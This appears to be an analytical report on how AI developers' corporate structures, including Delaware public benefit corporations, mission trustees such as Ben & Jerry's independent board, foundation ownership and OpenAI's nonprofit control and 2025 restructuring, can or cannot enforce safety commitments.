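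OpenAI isn't listed, so its stockholders still need the full 2 per cent to sue over the mission. According to jeanne-s, Microsoft holds 27 per cent and SoftBank 11, and stockholders this large have strong financial reasons not to sue. OpenAI's employees together own about a quarter of the company, so some of them could in principle combine their shares to reach 2 per cent.

People without stock can't sue under section 367, even if a model harms them. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could sue if OpenAI strayed from its mission. This seems inconsistent with section 367, which applies to any action to enforce the balance, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on nonprofit law or on promises that OpenAI made to the state.

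### Selling the company

The legal difference between a PBC and an ordinary company is clearest when someone wants to buy the company. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they generally have to seek the best price reasonably available. Lawyers call this the Revlon duty, after a 1986 case involving the cosmetics company.

Suppose an AI developer has decided to sell and receives two cash offers. One bidder offers $100 a share and plans to close the safety-testing team. The other offers $90 and promises to keep it. An ordinary corporation's board would normally have to take the $100. A PBC board could take the $90 and explain that the testing team protects the public. It could also take the $100, as long as it had weighed the consequences.

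In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis applies this to Twitter. He argues that Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum. This may overstate the pressure on them, because Delaware courts often let an ordinary board refuse to sell at all. But a PBC board would at least have had a lawful reason to care about who the buyer was.

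A Delaware court first ruled on the question in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). The case concerned MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 MPower was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two of those lenders, which already owned about 25 per cent of its stock, offered new financing that would raise their share to nearly 85 per cent. They would get the new stock for $2.25 a share, whereas investors had paid $15.50 in 2021.

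A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers, and approved the deal. Stockholders who owned more than half of the company had objected in writing and asked for a vote, but never got one. A group that owned almost 30 per cent sued.

Cook ruled that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price in a sale, because their duty to balance three interests is incompatible with maximizing one of them. He left open whether courts should check that the board struck a reasonable balance. He dismissed the case because the stockholders accepted that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for a better price, not how it balanced the other interests.

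Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a PBC board should have significant protection if it is informed and disinterested and has a rational purpose. The plaintiffs were investors whose stakes had shrunk, and nobody in the case was trying to enforce MPower's mission. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the deal was good for students. The ruling makes it safer for a board to turn down money for the public's sake, but it also protects a board that accepts a low price for some other reason.

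### What other PBCs can tell us

Researchers don't have a full count of these companies. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public data in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing with the state. The center found no comprehensive public list for Delaware, which is probably one of the states with the most benefit corporations. This makes it difficult to determine how many Delaware PBCs send out their statements on time, or how many later convert back to ordinary companies.

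Publicly traded PBCs are easier to find, but there aren't many. Besides Veeva, they include the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Warby Parker's stated benefit is to provide access to products and services that promote good vision, and charitable giving is a core feature of Lemonade's insurance. These companies show that investors will buy stock in a PBC. But selling glasses serves both Warby Parker's mission and its profits, and Lemonade can give money away without withdrawing its main product. An AI developer that holds back its best model, by contrast, might lose its customers to a competitor within weeks.

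Variant's *AI Governance* makes a similar point about Anthropic. The company was acting on its mission when it called for the world to build a way to slow down AI development, but a slowdown would also have preserved its lead over competitors. The call could still have been sincere, but outsiders can't learn much about how a PBC balances its interests from a decision that serves all of them.

### The form used backwards

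Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that want to add a public purpose. Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026) argues that OpenAI used the form in the opposite direction. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission and became a public benefit corporation in 2025 to make room for profit.

Goldblatt thinks this reversal keeps three parts of the law from working as intended. First, the law protects directors who balance profit against a public benefit. If Warby Parker gives away glasses, its directors are protected for earning less than they could have. OpenAI started with the mission, so the same law now protects its directors for doing less for the mission than they could have. Second, the law shields directors from damages for the decisions that a company with a mission most needs to police. Third, the law requires directors to balance, but OpenAI's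 mission is so broad, and profit now such a legitimate aim, that no benchmark remains for telling a good balance from a bad one.

In 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain objected that directors of OpenAI's new company would no longer have a primary duty to advance the charitable mission. The company's final charter addresses part of this objection by requiring directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. This rule is much stricter than section 365, and it shows that a PBC can rank the interests instead of just balancing them.

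However, the clause only helps if someone treats a decision as a safety question. Whether to release a dangerous model is clearly such a question. But a company can also become less safe by moving researchers to product work or tightening its launch schedule, which look like ordinary business decisions. Goldblatt likewise worries about commercial pressure that never triggers a formal check, and doubts that even a stricter PBC law would address it.

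He also argues that leadership matters more than legal form. His evidence is a confrontation in February 2026 in which Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense, while OpenAI, which has a more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. This compares two companies in one dispute, and they differed in their customers and finances as well as their leaders. It shows that an elaborate structure doesn't guarantee resistance, but it can't show that structure makes no difference.

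### Asking more of the form

A company can adopt a stricter duty without a change in Delaware law. Its charter or bylaws can require it to report every year, publish the report, and have an outsider assess it against an independent standard. Its board can also choose objectives that the company might fail to meet. A company could hardly fail to meet an objective like "promote responsible AI". But if the objective is for an outside laboratory to finish a biological-weapons test before every release, and this happens for only seven releases out of eight, the company would have to report that.

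The charter could go further and make a failure to balance the three interests count as bad faith. Directors would then risk having to pay damages personally. That might make them more careful, but it could also make good directors hard to recruit, or lead boards to keep longer minutes without making their models safer. Greco and Guarnera already advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. These records would help a court identify a board that never considered safety, but they would do little about a board that discussed safety and then released the model anyway.

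Even without such changes, the legal room to put safety before profit has some value. A PBC's directors and investors can't easily make the mistake, described by Hart and Zingales, of thinking that the law forbids directors to put anything before profit. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, warns that the board may not resolve conflicts in the shareholders' favour. When a chief executive proposes an expensive delay, no director can end the discussion by claiming that it would be illegal. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) defends the form on similar grounds, but cautions that it is "not a free pass" for directors who can't say which interests they considered.

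According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow its public-benefit provisions even if the special stock that lets its trust elect most of the board passed to someone who didn't share the mission. But that person could elect directors who sincerely believed that faster releases were best for humanity, and those directors could reach the opposite decision while applying the same charter and balancing the same three interests.

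## Trusts and foundations that can overrule investors: experience outside AI

A public-benefit charter changes what directors may consider, but investors can still choose the directors. Some companies give part of that power to a mission guardian, which has no stake in the profits and can overrule the investors. A guardian may appoint directors, veto certain decisions, or both.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, study guardians who also choose their own successors. Neither investors nor the public these guardians are supposed to serve can replace them, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". They are also hard to motivate. A company can pay an ordinary director in stock, which gains value when profits rise, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a company benefits society.

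### Too little or too much

Suppose five trustees can block any release by an AI developer, and the chief executive wants to release a model with weak safeguards. The trustees meet four times a year and know only what managers tell them. They hear that investors will withhold the next $10 billion if the release is late, so they approve it. Critics usually argue that guardians like these know too little and give in to pressure. Fried and Reiter say that investors, business partners, founders, and employees paid in shares may wear them down.

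Fried and Reiter are more interested in the opposite failure, in which the trustees block a model that is safe enough. This could hurt both investors and the public. The company might lose, say, $10 billion in sales, and its best engineers might leave for a competitor that tests less carefully and soon releases something more dangerous.

Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for cases where guardians harm both investors and their own mission, as the guardians themselves understand it. A loss to investors alone doesn't qualify, because guardians are supposed to give up profit when the mission requires it. Fried and Reiter think double trouble occurred at OpenAI when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and before that at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker.

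### The bargain with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through stock with extra votes, and used that control to pay livable wages and oppose growth hormones in dairy cows. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50 per cent from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, the British consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*.

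To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share control of its new subsidiary with an independent board. Unilever appointed the chief executive, through whom it controlled the staff, the budget and daily operations. It also filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director.

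The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's name in a way that a majority of directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. It also divided up the company's charitable donations, which Unilever promised to continue for at least ten years.

Like any contract about a mission, the agreement was incomplete. It let the company's social objectives evolve if they stayed consistent with its "historical social mission". The charter described that mission as progressive, nonpartisan and seeking to eliminate injustices in "local, national and international communities". The agreement didn't specify which injustices, or what should happen when a decision concerned both the mission and operations.

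For two decades, the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008, according to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If the board's account is accurate, the owner gave up a saving because the guardian insisted, which is what a guardian is for. But relations were often tense, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

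### The decision on sales in Israel

Since the late 1980s, Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories. In July 2020 the board, now chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan to end them. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbade him to refuse customers in one place while serving customers in another.

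In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The board and Unilever disagreed even about the announcement. The chief executive added a sentence saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

Most of the anger was directed at Unilever. More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued Unilever and Ben & Jerry's. Israel's competition authority opened an investigation, and investors filed a securities-fraud suit, which a court dismissed. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's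 board in July 2022.

Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by transferring the Israeli business to him, including the rights to the Hebrew version of the brand. The independent directors' attempt to end the sales had helped give Zinger, a licensee whose contract had been about to expire, the right to sell the ice cream indefinitely.

### The fight over the board

The board sued Unilever in July 2022, claiming that the transfer broke the merger agreement. They settled that December, so no court ruled on the claim. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human-rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or payments to the farmers.

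The settlement led to more disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations, stopped the company from speaking about Israel on social media and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, and said the foundation's trustees had resisted oversight.

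Greenfield resigned from his ceremonial role in September 2025, saying that the independence guaranteed in 2000 was gone, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). In December Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. It kept a 19.9 per cent stake, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

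During the spin-off, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served. This made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required the remaining independent directors to sign its code of conduct, but they resigned instead, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. Magnum maintains that it acted within its rights, but the former directors call its actions corporate overreach and have challenged them in court.

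The foundation won permission to join the lawsuit in March 2026. In July it warned that its operations were at risk without new money, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing funding (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). On 21 August a federal judge dismissed major parts of the suit, but several claims about corporate control and money survived (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*).

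Five days later the company announced three new independent directors. According to Ben & Jerry's (2026), the company found them through an executive search firm, and they had experience in civil rights, economic justice and environmental justice. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Wells-Spackman (2026) reports Cohen's objection that the company had added them improperly. The company replied that it was following the merger agreement, and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely.

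By late October the founders were exploring a plan to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum said the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. A spokesperson told Food Processing that the company had recently taken stands on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, and it sells a flavour with an anti-authoritarian theme. The new directors may also prove independent. But they were chosen after Magnum's new rules removed their predecessors, so they know what can happen to directors who fight the parent company.

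### What caused the damage

Fried and Reiter describe the episode as a spectacular failure in which Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6 per cent in July 2021, wiping out almost $10 billion. But Unilever also published disappointing results that month, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices.

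Separating the two causes would require knowing how the shares would have moved without the announcement. If similar companies had fallen 5 per cent on the same cost pressures, the boycott would explain only one percentage point of Unilever's fall, or about $1.5 billion. That would still be more than four times what Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's, but far less than $10 billion.

The other losses are also hard to attribute to the board. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but a Reuters headline linked his exit to a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and to Peltz's arrival. New York's state pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever stock, about 0.07 per cent of the roughly $150 billion company, and other investors bought those shares. The losses that clearly came from the dispute are the legal bills, years of managers' time, and at least $25 million in promised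 payments.

There is better evidence that the guardians damaged their own mission. Without the announcement, Zinger would probably have remained a licensee, and a later board could have tried again. But this was one decision in more than twenty years, and a fair account of the board would include the Waterbury factory.

Part of the problem was that the board could object to a licence but had too little control to win the dispute. Unilever employed the staff, ran the website and could give the business to Zinger. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

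Ben & Jerry's board might not have prevailed even with full control of the company. OpenAI's board had full control in 2023 and still had to back down when employees threatened to leave. Full control for Ben & Jerry's board might also have cost Unilever more, since Unilever could not have ended the boycott by settling with Zinger.

The politics of the issue made everything worse. No state had a law requiring its pension fund to punish a company for refusing milk from hormone-treated cows. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott was outside the company's historical mission, which they say focused exclusively on causes such as sustainability and charity. The directors have a better case than that, because the charter mentioned injustice in international communities. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of these disputes.)

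A narrower mission might have prevented the conflict or made it easier to settle. AI developers have chosen very broad missions. Trustees whose job is to make AI benefit humanity could reasonably take a position on weapons contracts, election advertising or which governments may use a model, and they would make powerful enemies whatever they decided.

### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined outside investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors in the first two had no way to remove the guardians, while Anthropic has a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of stockholders do so. Fried and Reiter observe that both companies without a kill switch had a public meltdown, and they predict that few others will go without one.

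Both arrangements failed, but two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. If 90 per cent of such arrangements eventually failed, two chosen at random would both fail 81 per cent of the time. If only 30 per cent failed, both would still fail 9 per cent of the time. The two failures are therefore evidence of a high failure rate, but they don't rule out a fairly low one. Publicity also skews the sample, because a guardian who quietly persuades an owner to keep a factory open doesn't make the news.

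Fried and Reiter accept that some guardians might work well indefinitely. The cases are more useful for showing how a guardian can fail than for estimating how often. Before the Ben & Jerry's case, critics mostly worried that guardians would be too weak. An AI developer designing a trust now has to consider what happens if the trustees misuse their powers, and whether the company can correct them without making them powerless.

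### Foundations that live on the profits

Foundations and trusts control some very large companies, and many of these have done well. They include Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and the American chocolate company Hershey. In Denmark, roughly 1,400 such foundations account for 5 to 10 per cent of the economy, about half of research and development, and more than 70 per cent of the stock market's value, according to figures cited by Hwang and Lund. Their share of the stock market is probably so much larger than their share of the economy because a few of the companies are enormous.

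Steen Thomsen and Henry Hansmann found in 2013 that foundation-owned companies perform as well as investor-owned ones. In a 2021 study of Danish companies, they linked this performance to how the foundations govern. The result is surprising under standard theory, because the foundations' boards choose their own members and nobody can buy the company and replace them.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that founders usually give foundations companies that are already successful, so some of these businesses might have done well under any owner. The results are still evidence against the idea that self-appointed boards inevitably ruin companies.

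Fried and Reiter think these companies avoided the trouble at Ben & Jerry's because their foundations, like other investors, want the companies to make a profit. The trustees who control Hershey use its dividends to support a school, and they would breach their duty if they chose directors who put other goals before profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and it also funds medical research and humanitarian work. To do both, it needs the company to keep making money.

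| Company | Who controls it | What the controller is for | Would the mission require giving up profitable products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Stable ownership; funding research and humanitarian work | Seldom |
| Carlsberg | Carlsberg Foundation | Funding research in science and the humanities | Seldom |
| Hershey | Milton Hershey School Trust | Supporting a school | Seldom |
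| Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025 | Unilever, sharing power with the independent board | Protecting the social mission and the brand | Sometimes |

Suppose a foundation owns 30 per cent of a drug company whose best drug earns $4 billion a year, all paid to shareholders. Withdrawing the drug would cost the foundation $1.2 billion a year in grants, so it has the same financial reason as any other shareholder to keep the drug on the market. Because it has this profit stake, the foundation isn't really a mission guardian in the sense used here.

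Carlsberg shows the limits of comparing these foundations with the trustees of an AI developer. Its foundation can give scientists the dividends from beer without asking whether the world would be better off with less beer. An AI developer's trustees are supposed to ask that kind of question about the company's main product. Carlsberg's foundation has never had to consider withdrawing its bestseller, so its record doesn't show whether AI trustees would withdraw theirs.

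The law also limits how far these companies can depart from their investors' interests. Hershey is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors have to put stockholders first. Danish directors can be liable if they intentionally or negligently cause their company a loss.

Even when interests are this well aligned, control by a foundation has drawbacks. Hershey's trustees wanted to sell their shares and spread the school's money across other investments, but state officials blocked them. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argued in 2008 that blocking the sale made both shareholders and society worse off.

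Protection from takeovers does carry over to AI. A hedge fund can't force out the management of Novo Nordisk while the foundation controls the board, so the company can wait years for research to become profitable. The same protection would help an AI developer whose safety work lowers profits for several years before it earns customers' trust. It would help much less if the safety work never became profitable.

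### Purpose in place of shareholders

Hwang and Lund offer a more hopeful theory of why companies without shareholder control succeed. Shareholders ordinarily monitor managers and vote to keep them from serving themselves. Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can partly replace this oversight, because it gives managers a goal, motivates employees, and gives outsiders a standard for criticising the company. They count Anthropic among their examples.

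The theory answers a difficulty with the leading explanation, which Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980, that nonprofit status reassures customers who can't judge quality. Hwang and Lund note that nonprofit colleges survive even though parents can now consult detailed college rankings. But a purpose can discipline managers only if people agree on what it requires. At Ben & Jerry's, the board and the owner both claimed to be acting on the company's values while they sued each other.

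Hwang and Lund also argue that nonprofit control makes a business more stable. They cite a 2025 study of US hospitals by Katharina Lewellen, Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios, which found that 0.9 per cent of for-profit hospitals and 0.2 per cent of nonprofits closed each year. At those rates, about 165 of every 1,000 for-profit hospitals would close over twenty years, compared with about 39 of every 1,000 nonprofits.

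This stability may be very valuable to patients in a small town, but for AI safety it has drawbacks as well as benefits. Part of the hospital gap comes from for-profit owners closing hospitals that perform badly, and a developer with a safety mission might also have to shut something down. A strong sense of purpose could make that harder if the staff come to believe the world needs their company to stay at the frontier.

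Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for attempts to build a commitment to safe AI into a startup's legal structure, and distinguishes a greedy-shareholder problem from a greedy-director problem. In the first, shareholders push the board to put returns before safety. Venture capitalists are well placed to do this because they often pay in stages and can make the next payment depend on faster releases. In the second, directors put returns first without being pushed, because they want the profit themselves.

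Having a guardian appoint the directors helps protect against greedy shareholders, who can no longer elect the board but can still withhold money. It helps protect against greedy directors only if the guardian appoints people without large stakes in the company. A director with $200 million in stock could lose $40 million if a delay cut the share price by a fifth, no matter who appointed her.

But removing the financial stake doesn't solve the problem Fried and Reiter identified. A trustee with no stock gains nothing by approving a dangerous model, but also loses nothing by blocking a harmless one or skipping the meeting. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's broke down even though its independent directors weren't greedy shareholders or greedy directors.

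### Designing a better guardian

These cases suggest several improvements, beginning with how to choose guardians. Ben & Jerry's directors picked each other, which kept Unilever out of the selection but let the board move towards causes Unilever had never expected. If the company picks the guardians, they are likely to be too accommodating. An AI developer could instead ask several outside institutions to nominate candidates with expertise in fields such as biosecurity or computer security, and let the serving trustees choose among them.

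Setting fixed terms at the outset would also help. A nine-year limit would have been unremarkable in the 2000 agreement, but Magnum imposed one about 25 years later and counted past service, which in effect dismissed directors who had already served that long.

Trustees also need their own access to information. Anyone could see where Ben & Jerry's sold ice cream, but only insiders can see the test results of an unreleased AI model. The trustees should receive these results at the same time as managers and be able to question the testers in private. Otherwise the chief executive can influence their decision by choosing what to show them.

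A guardian needs staff and money that the company can't cut off. In the 2022 lawsuit, the Ben & Jerry's board alleged that Unilever had refused to pay the independent directors. The foundation's troubles show how vulnerable a body is when its opponent funds it. An endowment earning 4 per cent would need $125 million to produce $5 million a year. That is a lot for an ice cream company but very little for a large AI developer. If the endowment held the developer's own stock, though, it would lose money whenever its trustees delayed a profitable model.

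The hardest part to design is how guardians can be removed. If investors can easily dismiss them, they will probably do too little, but if nobody can, reckless guardians may do great damage before they leave. One compromise is a kill switch with a high threshold. Another is to let an independent arbitrator rule quickly on what the mission covers and remove guardians who act outside it. Such a ruling in 2021 might have settled whether a boycott was part of Ben & Jerry's historical mission before the dispute spread to Unilever's shareholders. Neither compromise would work if the company could change the rules on its own, as Magnum did with the bylaws.

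Finally, the guardian's power should match its mission. Trustees appointed to prevent catastrophes need the power to stop a release, but they don't need to choose the advertising or approve the budget. A veto suits them because it takes effect without the staff's cooperation. A developer could limit the veto to models that reach a stated danger threshold, and require the trustees to give written reasons and renew each veto every 90 days. These limits would leave less room for fights over unrelated causes.

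The veto would also have to cover selling or licensing the model to someone else. Otherwise the company could do what Unilever did in 2022 and transfer the disputed product to an owner the guardians can't overrule.

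## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. Its founding documents commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, rather than advancing "the private gain of any person". It raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against its later restructuring. That was far too little for the computers its researchers wanted. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, sold stakes in it to investors, and left the charity's board in control.

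Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligations under its statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The Charter includes an unusual safety commitment that if a safety-conscious project sharing OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it.

The directors owed their duty to the charity's mission, so they would not have breached it if the company had never made a profit. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

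OpenAI also capped investors' returns at 100 times their original stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. An investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. The cap would have mattered greatly if AGI had produced the wealth that OpenAI expected. But it gave investors little reason to be patient about the next release, because they kept their full share of the returns until their investment had grown a hundredfold.

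Sam Altman told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. The board used its power to dismiss him that November.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

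By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. About 700 of roughly 770 employees (91 per cent), including Sutskever, signed a letter in which they threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would come back under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

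The directors' reasons came out slowly. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

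The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. WilmerHale concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

The episode is therefore an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit can enforce a safety commitment, because the directors were trying to remove a chief executive whose word they no longer trusted, not to block a dangerous model. Their distrust matters for safety because directors rely on managers to tell them what a model can do. The directors also handled the removal badly, leaving employees with almost no evidence for judging the decision. Some employees might have stayed if the board had explained itself.

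### Why the legal right was not enough

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. The boss learns enough to choose with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the boss could always overrule him.

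Suppose a safety committee learns enough to judge a new model for itself in 20 per cent of cases, and managers do in 90 per cent. Managers make the real decision when they are informed and the committee is not, which is 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9). If 80 per cent of their proposals match what an informed committee would have chosen, the committee gets the result it wants about 78 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.72 × 0.8). With its own expert staff, the committee might be informed in 70 per cent of cases and would then get the result it wants about 92 per cent of the time.

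In the model, closer supervision gives subordinates less reason to investigate, because they expect their boss to overrule them. If managers became informed in only 50 per cent of cases, the committee would get the result it wants 82 per cent of the time, and most of the benefit of the extra staff would disappear. Nothing happens in the model when neither side knows enough, but an AI developer's training run or test may continue even if nobody fully understands it.

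Better information would not have been enough in November 2023, because the board also depended on people who could leave. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that power comes from access to a critical resource as well as from owning it. Someone who has worked with the resource for years becomes hard to replace and can withhold her work even if she owns none of it.

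Zingales gives the example of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994 fund managers who held about 30 per cent of its shares rebelled against a generous pay deal for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, senior executives followed him, and their new agency took some of the old one's most important clients. The shareholders still owned the original company, but it had lost much of what made it valuable.

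OpenAI's board was in an even weaker position. Hart and Moore treat an owner's power as the right to exclude people from an asset. The board could dismiss employees from OpenAI, but this would not have cut them off from the technology, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its existing models. Employees who moved to Microsoft might have resumed much of their work.

### The restructuring of October 2025

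In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. The *Not for Private Gain* letter, whose signatories included law professors, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan.

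The letter's central objection was that if the nonprofit gave up control, no public official could enforce the mission against the people running the business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of any Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Stockholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, but according to the letter, they would probably want more profit. The letter also pointed out that building AGI had never been OpenAI's mission, so needing more money to build AGI was not enough to justify the change.

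In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (May 2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a separate petition from nonprofits and labour leaders rested on "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. But by then OpenAI had dropped the most controversial part of the plan and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. Delaware says the two attorneys general prompted this change.

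OpenAI argued that the revised plan would let it raise the capital it needed, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 after securing 20 concessions. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety.

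The letter had listed six safeguards in the old structure. OpenAI kept some of them in a narrower form:

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | Plan the letter opposed | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce a duty to the mission | Yes | No | Yes, for the nonprofit's directors |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
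| Majority of directors independent | Yes | Unknown | Promised |
| Nonprofit owns any AGI | Yes | Not by default | Nonprofit has access to the company's technology |
| Promise to stop and help a safer rival | Yes | Unknown | Still in the Charter |

The first row matters most for safety commitments. The mission used to come first in every decision, but outside safety and security, the company's directors now have only the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC).

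The restructuring also gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion.

This makes the Foundation extremely rich, but it also makes caution expensive. If a long delay cut the company's value by 5 per cent, the Foundation would lose $10 billion, ten times the $1 billion minimum it had planned to spend in a year. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to extra shares only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The higher the price goes beyond that, the more shares the Foundation gets, so a risky strategy that might produce enormous growth is worth more to it than to an ordinary stockholder with the same 26 per cent.

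Directors are not allowed to consider any of this money when they decide a safety question. But they know that the Foundation's charitable budget depends on it, and they can sincerely believe that staying ahead of less careful competitors also serves the mission.

### The same people on two boards

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and a right to remove them. Not For Private Gain notes that the right to remove directors isn't exclusive. The Foundation would still choose the replacement for any director who was removed.

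But the two boards have almost the same members. In mid-2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. In July it added two more people to both boards. The new directors both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a later report by some of the campaign's members.

If the company's directors approve a release that the Foundation ought to prevent, the Foundation's strongest remedy is to replace them. But this would need the votes of the same people, who also sit on the Foundation's board, and they would have to conclude that they had failed as directors of the company.

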